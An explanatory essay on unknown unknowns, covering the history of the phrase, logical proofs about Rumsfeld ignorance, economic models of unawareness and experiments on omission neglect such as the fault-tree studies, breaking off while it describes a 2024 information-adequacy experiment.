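# Unknown unknowns and the limits of self-knowledge: how people can reason about gaps in their own information

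## What unknown unknowns are and where the idea came from

An unknown unknown is something a person does not know and is unaware of not knowing. The phrase became famous through a Pentagon press briefing in 2002, but American engineers had used it since the 1960s, and philosophers have worried about the problem since Plato. Unknown unknowns cause trouble in medicine, engineering and intelligence work for much the same reason: people do not look for answers to questions that have not occurred to them.

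A man has been thirsty for weeks, gets up several times a night to urinate, and finds that print has gone blurry. He has type 2 diabetes. He may know this because a doctor has tested his blood and told him. He may have wondered about diabetes and be waiting for the test result, in which case the diagnosis is a known unknown for him, a question he can state and knows he cannot answer. He may have thought of diabetes and dismissed it because he is sure that only overweight people get it. Or he may never have thought of it. He puts the thirst down to a hot summer and the blurry print to his age, and does not see that one illness could explain both.

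If he has dismissed diabetes, or never thought of it, he does not know that he is ill or that he is missing anything, so both cases count as unknown unknowns. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Smithson distinguishes "false conviction", where people wrongly think they know about something, from cases where they are not aware of it at all. He considers this probably the most important distinction among unknown unknowns. The man who never thought of diabetes is in the second state, usually called unawareness. The possibility has not come to mind, so he has no opinion on it.

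The two conditions call for different remedies. A man with a false conviction about diabetes already knows what to ask. He can look up who gets it or ask a pharmacist, and either would correct him if he is willing to listen. Smithson recommends checking such beliefs against several sources, holding them to a stricter standard of proof, and trying to explain them to somebody else. This advice does little for the man who is unaware, because he has no belief about diabetes to check. Confirming what he does believe, that the summer was hot and that he is fifty-three, would not reveal the gap. He first has to learn of the possibility, perhaps from a friend who had the same symptoms or a doctor working through a list.

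The psychologists Kaidi Wu and David Dunning also use diabetes as an example, in Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns*. They write that a third of people with type 2 diabetes fail to recognise the illness because they lack the concept that would let them see their separate symptoms as one warning. They call this hypocognition, the lack of any word or mental representation for a thing. A third seems high for hypocognition, since many people with undiagnosed diabetes have surely heard of the disease and just never thought they might have it. But they fail to recognise the illness either way, which is a good reason to use "unawareness" for both lacking an idea and failing to think of it.

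The missing possibility can be ordinary. Smithson gives the example of drug trials, in which researchers who test a medicine on its own cannot learn how it interacts with the other medicines a patient takes. They may understand each drug well without ever having considered the combination.

False conviction and unawareness often occur together, because people who are confident in a wrong explanation see no reason to look for another. The two can also be hard to tell apart. Smithson puts denial among the unknowns people are not aware of, and distinguishes it from simple unawareness by how they react when someone raises the matter. His example is a man adamant that the climate is not changing. That man has considered the possibility and rejected it, so his seems to be a false conviction, and one he will not check.

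### What it takes to have a known unknown

The philosopher Wilholt (2020) argues in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* that admitting ignorance is quite demanding. He starts with the puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno* of how anyone can look for a thing while wholly ignorant of what it is. If ignorance consisted of true statements that a person does not yet know, picking one to investigate would require already knowing it. Wilholt answers that people direct their inquiries at questions, which they can have in mind without knowing the answers.

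Building on the work of Sylvain Bromberger, he sets out five conditions for being consciously ignorant about a question:

- the person understands the question and is aware of it;
- she does not know a correct answer;
- the question has a correct answer;
- she believes that she does not know it;
- she believes that there is one to be had.

Columbus failed the fourth condition. He asked how far Japan lay from the Canary Islands and trusted his answer, but the true distance is almost five times what he believed. People in the Stone Age failed the first condition because they did not know how cloud formation affects the world's climate and, as far as anyone can tell, could not have framed the question. Newton's case is different. He could ask how light waves travel and knew that he didn't have the answer, but he wrongly believed that the question had no answer.

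This analysis also resolves an old paradox, that the more people learn, the more ignorant they become. When climate scientists realised that they did not know how much clouds contribute, they turned a piece of opaque ignorance, Wilholt's term for unknown unknowns, into a question they could work on. They were no more ignorant about clouds than their ancestors had been, so a growing list of open questions can be a sign of progress.

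### Credence

The standard way to express how strongly someone believes something is a credence, a number between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 thinks rain is about as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of seven red balls and three white ones. A credence of 1 means certainty that something is true, and 0 means certainty that it is false.

Suppose that the thirsty man, before diabetes has occurred to him, gives a credence of 0.6 to the hot weather, 0.3 to salty food and 0.1 to a new pill. These add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the three is to blame. He has no credence in diabetes at all, which is different from a credence of 0, because 0 would be a very firm opinion that diabetes is not the cause. Had he considered diabetes and dismissed it, he would have a credence in it, perhaps 0.02, and a blood test could raise that. But because his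 three credences already add up to 1, he will behave as if diabetes were impossible. When a doctor mentions it, he will have to lower the other credences to make room for it.

### History of the idea and the phrase

In Plato's *Apology*, an account of the Greek philosopher Socrates' speech at his trial, the oracle at Delphi declares that no one is wiser than Socrates. He tries to prove the oracle wrong by questioning people with a reputation for knowledge, and finds that they hold false beliefs about what they know. A politician wrongly thinks he is wise. The poets explain their own poems worse than almost anyone else present could. The craftsmen know their trades better than Socrates does, but this leads them to think they are also wise in other important matters. Socrates concludes that his one advantage is that "what I do not know I do not think I know either" (Harold North Fowler's 1914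 translation). Daily Philosophy's *Socrates on Knowing Nothing* points out that the popular version, in which he knows that he knows nothing, does not occur in Plato.

Questioning suited these people because they already had opinions on the subject. Wilholt calls the step from error to recognised ignorance "Socratic progress" and illustrates it with the slave boy in the *Meno*, who thinks he can double the area of a square, discovers that his method fails, and is then ready to inquire. It is less clear how questioning can help someone who has never thought of the subject, unless the questioner happens to raise it.

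In 1955 two American psychologists, Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham, drew a grid that deals with ignorance of oneself and called it the Johari window, a blend of their first names. It sorts a person's behaviour, feelings and motives by whether the person knows about them and whether other people do. In Bergquist's *The New Johari Window #2*, which stays close to Luft's own wording, the open quadrant holds what both the person and others know, and the blind quadrant holds what only others know. The remaining two hold what the person keeps hidden and what nobody knows. How much others see that a person misses is a question for experiments. The grid also has no obvious place for a known unknown, as when a manager knows that her staff see some fault in her but cannot tell which.

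The phrase itself seems to have spread in the 1960s. The chemist Melvin Calvin spoke of the "unknown unknown" in a 1962 commencement address, and in 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Both are earlier than the first example that the slang lexicographer Lighter (2011) could confirm, which comes from 1969 Senate hearings on the defence budget. His message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *unknown unknowns*, also mentions a possible use in a 1950 social-work journal, which he could not verify.

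Defence contractors had a practical reason to care about unknown unknowns, because the Pentagon wanted them to price an aircraft or missile before anyone had finished designing it. Walter Poole's history of weapons buying for the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) Historical Office describes a 1968 industry study in which Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell took part. Drake separated problems that a contractor knew about and believed he could solve from "unanticipated unknowns". A contractor could estimate the costs of the former fairly precisely, but could not estimate the costs of the latter at all. On the C-5A, a giant transport plane, ordinary steel brakes proved inadequate and engineers had to develop beryllium ones.

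The industry shortened the phrase to "unk-unk". Double-Tongued Dictionary's *unk-unk* defines it as a problem that nobody had anticipated or could have, and notes that the term has since spread to the military, government and business. The entry quotes a March 1970 line from *Time* that aerospace men had "a severe case" of unk-unks. The following year, *Time*'s *The Troubled Blue Yonder* blamed them for trouble with the C-5A and the Rolls-Royce engine meant for Lockheed's TriStar airliner. After cost overruns, the Air Force cut its C-5A order from 115 planes to 81, which cost Lockheed $200 million. Rolls-Royce collapsed, and Lockheed had 17 engines for the 178 TriStars it had sold.

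Some of this was self-serving. A contractor who has bid too low has good reason to blame the overrun on things nobody could have foreseen, and Time remarked that the price of the C-5A later looked arbitrarily low. The OSD Historical Office gives a clearer example, the Mark II electronics system for the F-111 aircraft, whose estimated cost rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. When William George, a Pentagon analyst, reviewed the programme that May, he found no major unexpected problems and blamed haste and unrealistic bidding. An overrun alone isn't evidence of an unknown unknown, because people also get things wrong that they could have worked out.

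In *The Complementarity of Knowledge and Ignorance in Science*, the philosopher of science Ravetz (1993) wrote of "ignorance of ignorance", or "ignorance-squared". He argued that philosophers from Plato to the Renaissance had recognised it, that Galileo and Descartes replaced it with confidence in unlimited progress, and that scientific training now conditions students to remain ignorant of their ignorance. This is a broad historical claim for a three-page opinion piece, and the engineers who spoke of unk-unks had evidently kept hold of the idea. Ravetz does offer one usable symptom, which is that figures grow more precise as the measurements behind them grow less accurate. The extra digits hide the ignorance from readers, and usually from the author too.

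In the same year the philosopher Ann Kerwin published a paper on medical ignorance. Others, including Smithson, have summarised it as a table of known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. The meaning of unknown knowns is less obvious, but one common reading is that they are things a person knows without realising it.

Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase famous at a briefing on 12 February 2002 (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*, 2002). A reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no direct link existed. According to the transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld answered that reports of something not having happened always interested him because, besides known knowns and known unknowns, there are unknown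 unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which tend to be the difficult ones. When a reporter asked whether this was an unknown unknown, he would not say. Another objected that reporters had asked only whether he knew of evidence, not about anything unknowable.

The objection was fair. As head of the Pentagon, Rumsfeld could find out whether it had such evidence, and the fact that unknown unknowns exist is not evidence for any particular one. He made a better case for the phrase later, in his memoir *Known and Unknown*. He had heard a variant of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both men sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Members of the commission worried that some intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. The phrase is a useful warning against that mistake.

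But Rumsfeld's definition has no separate category for false convictions. He describes unknown unknowns as gaps that people do not know exist, and known knowns as facts known with certainty, so a false conviction can only be classed as a known known. According to the CNN transcript of the same briefing, he said flatly that Iraq had an active programme to build weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the programmes had ended in the 1990s.

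### Unknown to whom, and when

Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is being considered. Rumsfeld calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown America has experienced, but the hijackers knew about them in advance. Wu and Dunning describe in Scientific American how the merchant Frederic Tudor shipped ice from Massachusetts to Martinique in 1806. His customers had never seen ice and saw no value in it, and the cargo melted unsold. Ice was common in Massachusetts, and it had apparently not occurred to Tudor that people might not know what it was for.

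After space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks, investigators commonly find that somebody working on the project knew the key fact but that it never reached the people in charge, according to i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*. So it is always worth asking whose unknown unknown is meant, and at what date. Every example given so far belongs to somebody else or to the past. Smithson observes that people can point out another person's unknown unknowns but not their own current ones. There is also a logical proof of this limit.

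To deal with such gaps, people first have to work out what they can know about the gaps from their own point of view, and then why missing information so easily goes unnoticed. Next, they have to test their own confidence and competence, consider other people's views, and search methodically for what they have overlooked. The search will miss some possibilities, so they also have to estimate how many there are, assign them a probability, and work out how to make decisions while they remain.

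## Can you know that there is something you have missed?

People can know that they have missed something, but not which thing it is. Smithson explains why for each of his two kinds of unknown unknown. Someone with a false conviction cannot report it as false, because nobody can sincerely claim to believe something she also believes is false. Someone who is unaware of a possibility cannot point out that her beliefs omit it, because she would have to think of it first. In 2018 the philosopher Kit Fine published a proof that covers both kinds and makes the assumptions explicit.

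### Fine's proof

In Fine's terms, a person is ignorant whether a statement p is true if she knows neither p nor its opposite, not-p. Someone who does not know whether she has diabetes is ignorant in this sense, and can easily admit it. *Ignorance*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a book by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, gives the example of someone who does not know whether Betty has a Buick. He can say so without contradicting himself, but he cannot know that "Betty has a Buick, and I do not know that she has", because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

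Fine's proof works in the same way. He starts from what he calls Rumsfeld ignorance, in which a person is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is. This is the logician's version of an unknown unknown. If K stands for "she knows that" and I for "she is ignorant whether", the definitions are:

- Ip = not Kp, and not K(not-p);
- p is an unknown unknown for her = Ip, and not KIp.

Now suppose that she knows p to be an unknown unknown for her.

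1. She knows this: "I am ignorant whether p, and I do not know that I am."
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So she knows that she is ignorant whether p.
3. Whatever a person knows is true. So it is true that she does not know that she is ignorant whether p.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so she cannot have known it.

Once the thirsty man realizes that he does not know whether he has diabetes, the diagnosis is a known unknown. He can still say without contradiction that it was an unknown unknown last month, because he is describing what he knew then.

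Fine also considers second-order ignorance, in which a person does not know whether she is ignorant. For example, a quiz contestant writes down "Canberra" as the capital of Australia but cannot tell whether she remembered it or guessed. Fine argues that she cannot know that she is in this state either. His argument requires an extra assumption, called the KK principle, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. This principle is the distinctive rule of S4, the system of logic Fine uses.

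By the KK principle, anyone who knows the answer also knows that they know it, and so knows that they are not ignorant of it. The contestant cannot tell whether she is ignorant, so she must be. Since she does not know that she is ignorant, the capital is an unknown unknown for her. If she knew that she had second-order ignorance, she could follow this reasoning and discover that the capital was an unknown unknown for her. Nobody can know that about themselves, so she cannot know that she has second-order ignorance.

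*Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* (2025) describes this last result as surprising. Since the contestant cannot know that she has second-order ignorance, she is also ignorant of whether she has it, ignorant of whether she is ignorant of that, and so on without end. Fine calls this a black hole. On his assumptions, for any question, a person either knows the answer, knows that she is ignorant, or is ignorant at every level.

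### Whether knowing means knowing that one knows

The contestant's case casts doubt on the KK principle. She seems aware that she cannot tell whether she knows the capital. If she learned it at school and still remembers it, she arguably knows it without knowing that she does. A defender of the principle could reply that someone so hesitant does not know the answer.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson gives an argument that does not depend on hesitation. A man judges the height of a distant tree by eye. He cannot distinguish heights an inch apart, so if the tree were 2 inches tall, he would not know that it was not 1 inch tall. The same goes for 3 inches and 2, and for every other such pair, and he knows this about his eyesight. He can see that the tree is not 1 inch tall, and by the KK principle, he knows that he knows this. But he would not know it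 if the tree were 2 inches tall, so he can conclude that the tree is not 2 inches tall. He can repeat the reasoning for 3 inches, 4 inches and so on. If the tree is 600 inches tall, he will eventually "know" that it is not, which is false.

Williamson blames the KK principle. To know something, a person needs a margin for error, so that they would still have been right if things had been slightly different. Knowing that one knows requires a further margin, and a person can have the first margin without the second. One could instead deny that the man knows the limits of his eyesight so exactly, or that knowledge survives hundreds of deductions in a row. But the need for a margin seems a good reason to doubt the principle even without the long chain of deductions.

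The four-step proof never used the principle, so it still holds if we reject the principle, and nobody can know of a particular statement that it is an unknown unknown for her. But it no longer follows that second-order ignorance is unknowable. The contestant may know the capital, and she can consistently know that she cannot tell whether she does. *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance* (2023), which starts from weaker assumptions than Fine's, shows that under a suitable condition, Rumsfeld ignorance is second-order ignorance together with ordinary ignorance of the answer. The contestant can know that she has second-order ignorance, but she cannot also know that she is ignorant of the capital.

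Carrara and colleagues take a different approach in *We Don't Know We Don't Know*. They accept that nobody can know her own Rumsfeld ignorance, but argue that asserting it can still be justified. In their logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of it exists, whether or not anybody has the proof. So the assertion "She is ignorant whether p and does not know that she is" can be justified even though she can never know it.

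That is true but not much help to her. Carrara and colleagues admit that it would be puzzling for someone to make the assertion about their own ignorance, so they have one person make it about another. A doctor can make it about a patient, for example, which nobody disputed. They also call Fine's limits an artefact of his formal system. That may be true of his result about second-order ignorance, but the four-step proof uses too little of the system for the criticism to apply. One of their scientific examples is research on smell, where methods borrowed from the study of vision have failed and nobody has any idea what the brain does instead. But the researchers are aware of that gap, so it is a known unknown.

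### Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

The four-step proof is about one particular statement, but "there is something I have missed" does not name one. A librarian whose catalogue lists 10,000 books but whose shelves hold 9,999 knows that a book is missing before she knows which one. In the same way, a person might know that she has missed some fact without knowing which fact it is.

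Fine uses the KK principle again to put a limit on this too. If a person can write down a finite list of statements, she cannot know that at least one of them is an unknown unknown for her. Suppose she did know this about a list of two, p and q, and that p is in fact an unknown unknown. She does not know that she is ignorant whether p, so for all she knows, she has the answer. But if she had it, she would know that she had it, and could conclude that q was the unknown unknown. Nobody can know that about a particular statement, so she can rule out having the answer to p. Then she knows that she is ignorant whether p, which contradicts the assumption that p is an unknown unknown. The same argument applies to q, and to longer lists.

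This is hard to accept. Suppose an encyclopaedia has 5,000 entries and every earlier edition contained mistakes. Its editor surely has excellent grounds for thinking that at least one entry she is confident about is wrong. Yet if the KK principle holds, she cannot know that the book contains an unknown unknown of hers. Without the principle, the argument fails and she can know this. Part of the fault may lie with the logic, which assumes that people draw every consequence of what they know. Either way, these proofs don't rule out her being 99% confident that the book contains one.

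The limit on lists matters less for unawareness, because people cannot list possibilities that have not occurred to them. But logicians needed a model in which people can be unaware of things before they could describe someone who knows she is unaware of something.

### Why the standard model leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event, such as rain, is the set of states in which it happens. A person knows that it is raining if it rains in every state she considers possible. She is ignorant in the sense that she cannot tell which state is the real one.

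Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that this leaves out an important kind of ignorance. They take an example from the economist Hart, who was planning a house and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wanted it. It would be absurd to say that he knew that he did not know about the regulations. So they set three conditions for being unaware of an event:

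- the person does not know that the event has occurred, and does not know that he does not know it ("plausibility");
- he never knows that he is unaware of that event ("KU introspection");
- he is also unaware of being unaware of it ("AU introspection").

They add a fourth condition on knowledge, necessitation, under which a person knows everything that is true in all states, such as that it is either raining or not raining. Together the four conditions make unawareness impossible. Suppose that Hart is unaware of the regulations. By AU introspection, he is also unaware that he is unaware of them. Plausibility, applied to this second unawareness, implies that he does not know that he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations. But by KU introspection, it is true in every state that he does not know that he is unaware of them, so by necessitation he does know that he does not know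 it, which is a contradiction.

Dropping necessitation barely helps. A man who has never heard of the regulations need not know even trivial truths about them, so Dekel and colleagues try a weaker condition, that he knows the obvious truths about whatever he is aware of. Under this condition, if he is unaware of anything, he is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to two features of the standard model. First, every statement is either true or false in every state, including the states the person has in mind. Second, whether he knows or is aware of a statement depends only on the states in which it is true. So the model cannot distinguish "it is raining or it is not" from a complicated truth about the regulations if both are true in every state. In the model, a person who grasps one must also grasp the other.

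Researchers dispute how much this rules out. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation is the wrong condition for someone who is unaware, and that the standard model works with a revised version. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that Dekel and colleagues apply their conditions in every state, even though some states only represent what a person thinks possible. If a trader believes the others are irrational, for example, an economist may include states in which they are, without predicting that anyone will behave that way. Fritz and Lederman build a three-state model in which a person is unaware of something even though necessitation holds in every state and the three conditions on unawareness hold in the real state.

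Two other common assumptions are that anyone aware of not-p is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p. Fritz and Lederman find that in a standard model these also rule out partial unawareness, even if they hold only in the real state. Whether the assumptions are reasonable depends on what "aware" means. They distinguish three senses, which are attending to a thing, having the concepts for it, and being able to process it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory has the concept of a silent dog, but he is not attending to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night until Holmes mentions it. Fritz and Lederman argue that for two of the three senses there is no reason to think the standard model inadequate.

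The original result is still a useful warning about lists of possibilities. The thirsty man's three explanations, with credences that add up to 1, form a small state space of this kind. It can represent his doubt about which of the three is right, but not the fact that he has not thought of diabetes.

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already built a model that allows for this in 1988. Schipper (2014) explains it in *Awareness*, a handbook chapter. Fagin and Halpern give each person a list of the sentences she is aware of in each state. She explicitly knows a sentence if it is on her list and true in every state she considers possible. Her list can include one sentence and leave out another that is true in exactly the same states, which removes the second feature that caused the trouble.

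Schipper gives the example of a firm being sold at a value of $100 a share. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cut the value by $20 but unaware of an innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer is aware of the innovation but unaware of the lawsuit. The model has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Schipper points out that only an outsider could use the model, because a buyer who saw it would become aware of the lawsuit. He also finds it strange to credit people with implicit knowledge of things they have never thought of, as though Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

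Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, solve the problem by using several sets of states instead of one. States in the richest set describe both the lawsuit and the innovation, while those in poorer sets leave out one or both. The buyer reasons within a set whose states describe the innovation but not whether there is a lawsuit. This is closer to how the sale looks to her, because she sees no gap in the list of states.

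### Knowing that one is unaware

None of this yet describes a buyer who suspects that the owner has thought of something she has not. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) extends Fagin and Halpern's model with a logic, first published in 2006, that can express the sentence "there is a fact of which I am unaware". A person can explicitly know that this sentence is true without knowing of any particular fact that she is unaware of it.

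In their example, an investor and a broker both know that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings, a possibility the investor has not thought of. The investor's list of sentences includes the one about the index and "the broker is aware of something that I am not", but nothing about Amazon's earnings. Both sentences are true, so he knows that he is missing something but has no idea what it is. This state of mind is consistent and probably common.

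*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrected a flaw in the logic. On the usual assumptions, a person could know that she had thought of everything or know that she had not, but she could not be unsure, as most people are most of the time. All the states she considered possible shared a single language, and she was aware of the same part of it in each, so "I am aware of everything" was true in all of them or in none. Halpern and Rêgo let the language vary from state to state. In some of the states she considers possible, her vocabulary covers everything that can be described, and in others it does not. She can then be unsure whether she has missed anything.

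### Where the evidence comes from

The logic shows that a person can know she is missing something, but it doesn't show how she could find out. Halpern and Rêgo's other example suggests that one source of evidence is what other people know. A family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help and that she is unaware of. She can know this without knowing what oncologists learn, because they have had years of training that she has not. Smithson accordingly recommends spending time with people whose knowledge differs from one's own. He adds that most people instead befriend those who share their beliefs, and therefore their blind spots.

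Other people can't help you find a gap that everybody shares. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor in 1948 who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She could have consulted every specialist in the world without hearing of it, but she might have remembered that new diseases had surprised doctors before. Past surprises are the other source of evidence, and they can come from one's own work. If a builder ran into an unexpected problem on each of his last ten houses, he has good reason to expect one on the eleventh, even if he has checked the plans and found nothing wrong. The philosopher Kyle Stanford reasons in a similar way from the history of science.

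A record like this depends on accurate memory. Smithson describes experiments from the 1970s in which Baruch Fischhoff and other psychologists asked people how likely various political events were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When an event had happened, people tended to remember rating it as more likely than they actually had. A builder who relies on memory will probably recall too few surprises, so before each job he would do better to write down what he expects to go wrong, and afterwards compare that with what did.

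## Why missing information goes unnoticed

A builder reading plans will probably notice a misplaced wall, but he is less likely to notice that the architect forgot a drain, because nothing on the plans marks where it should have been. People tend to judge an account by how well its parts fit together, and the parts can fit well even when one is missing. The thirsty man's explanations, the hot summer and his age, fit together easily.

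Having less information can even make an account more convincing, since two facts are easier than ten to fit into one story. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the habit of judging only from the information at hand "what you see is all there is". Consumer researchers call insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways it happens. A shopper may not notice that an advertisement leaves out something important, or she may guess that the missing information is similar to what the advertisement includes, for example that a beautiful kettle must also work well.

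In one experiment by Mantel and colleagues, 39 students read about a pen with four good features, such as writing smoothly and not skipping. They then rated those features and four that the description had left out, such as non-smear ink. Students in a neutral mood rated the omitted features 5.1 out of 7, while those put in a good mood rated them 4.3 and were less keen to buy the pen. Mantel and colleagues conclude that a good mood makes people more alert to gaps. A low rating is only indirect evidence that someone noticed a gap, and the groups were small. But in a later experiment that compared full and partial descriptions, the effect appeared only with the partial ones.

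Earlier studies found that expertise helps people notice missing information. This makes sense, because to notice that something is absent, a person needs some idea of what ought to be there. A keen cyclist who always compares bicycles by weight will notice when an advertisement doesn't give the weight, because she looks for it. Sherlock Holmes noticed the dog's silence because he expected a dog to bark at a stranger.

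### The car that would not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list omits important possibilities. The chapter *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. It used a fault tree, a diagram that helps engineers trace a failure back to its possible causes. The tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), each divided into more detailed causes, and a seventh called "all other problems".

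One group of students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the categories shown probably did not cover all possibilities.

Students with the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and a total of 39% to the starting system, ignition and mischief. If students whose tree lacked those three branches had noticed what was missing, they should have given about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it only 14%. The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

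| Who judged | Branches removed | "All other" with full tree | "All other" with branches removed | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches students could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were removed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This matters for safety because engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a system will fail.

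Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but in their data the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with about 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found the same pattern. People who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened tree, though they still did not adjust enough.

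Expertise gives people more possibilities to consider, but they still have to think of them at the right moment. A mechanic with 15 years of experience has certainly heard of ignition trouble, but might not think of it when diagnosing a car.

### Rival explanations

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate "all other problems". The first is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Causes that are not on the diagram come to mind less easily. The second is ambiguity, since a student who thinks of a bad spark plug may not be sure whether it belongs under "engine" or "all other problems". The third is credibility, since people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible their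 cover story was and had people generate causes themselves.

Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. A student who files a bad spark plug under "engine" still counts it as a reason for cars not to start, so ambiguity would not make her think starting failures are rarer overall. Trust in the diagram could explain that result, and it would make the students' judgments more reasonable, because the "other" category on a well-made list is usually small. But an engineer who inherits a fault tree from a colleague also has reason to trust it, and will be just as badly misled if the colleague forgot something.

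The figures in the last column of the table also depend on the first group's beliefs, because they show what the other students would have answered had they been consistent with that group. Nobody checked the figures against repair records. For example, the full tree may have made people overestimate mischief by mentioning it.

### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned this effect of mentioning things into a general theory of probability judgment. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, "something other than the battery" and "the starter, the fuel or something else other than the battery" cover the same cases, but people usually judge the second more probable.

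In the theory, a person finds a certain amount of support, or evidence, for each description. If A and B are the two possibilities she is comparing, and s stands for support, the probability she gives to A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler assume that people find no more support for a general description than they find in total for its parts when those are listed separately. Suppose a driver finds 30 units of support for a flat battery and 20 for "some other cause". She will put the probability of a flat battery at 30/50, or 60%. A friend then divides "some other cause" into the starter, the fuel and anything else, and the driver finds 15 units for each. Although she has learned nothing new about the car, she now lowers the probability of a flat battery to 30/75, or 40%, and raises that of the other causes from 40% to 60%.

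Their experiments confirmed that "unpacking" a possibility, or listing its parts, raises its judged probability, and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. The discrepancy between the parts and the whole was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. But asking about frequencies does not solve the problem. The fault-tree instructions asked about "every 100 times" a trip was delayed, and people still failed to account for most of the missing share.

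Unpacking also affects medical judgments. In the 2007 survey *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants read three cases and judged how probable various diagnoses were. Some saw two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest saw the same two with "other" divided into several diagnoses. Exactly one option was supposed to be right, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. In all three cases they added up to more, and the total was higher with the longer list.

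This makes it hard to tell which list gives the better answer. People may assign too little probability to "other" when it is a single item, and too much when it is split into specific diseases. Unpacking helps bring neglected possibilities to mind, but it doesn't show how probable they are.

Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, such as rain or no rain, the probabilities people give them will add up to 1. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which the probabilities added up to more than 1 or less than 1.

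A newer model, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), explains the effect of unpacking in another way. It assumes that people estimate a probability by calling a number of cases to mind and counting how many fit. Because a small number of cases can mislead, they also shift each estimate towards one half. If a person calls up N cases and α measures how strongly she shifts her estimates, dividing a possibility into M parts makes the parts exceed the whole by:

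(M − 1) × α / (N + 2α)

With eight cases and an α of 1, dividing "other" into three parts would add 20 percentage points. The model also predicts that two possibilities covering every case will add up to 1 on average, so the results of Idson and colleagues may not fit it either. But it shows how each item on a list could gain probability just because somebody asked about it, even if no new evidence came to mind.

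### Deciding on half the arguments

The students in the fault-tree experiment had a line marked "all other problems" to remind them that their list might be incomplete. People seldom get such a reminder in everyday life. For example, a driver waiting behind another car at a stop sign sees a gap in the traffic and honks because the car ahead does not move. Then he sees that it was waiting for a mother with a pram. He had assumed that he could see everything that mattered.

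In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested people's tendency to assume they have enough information. They recruited 1,501 people online in the United States and excluded 240 who failed an attention check. The remaining 1,261 read an article about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain.

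A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Two other groups read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side, with 503 people reading those for merging and 506 reading those for staying separate. Half of each one-sided group then rated their information, while the other half read the arguments they had missed.

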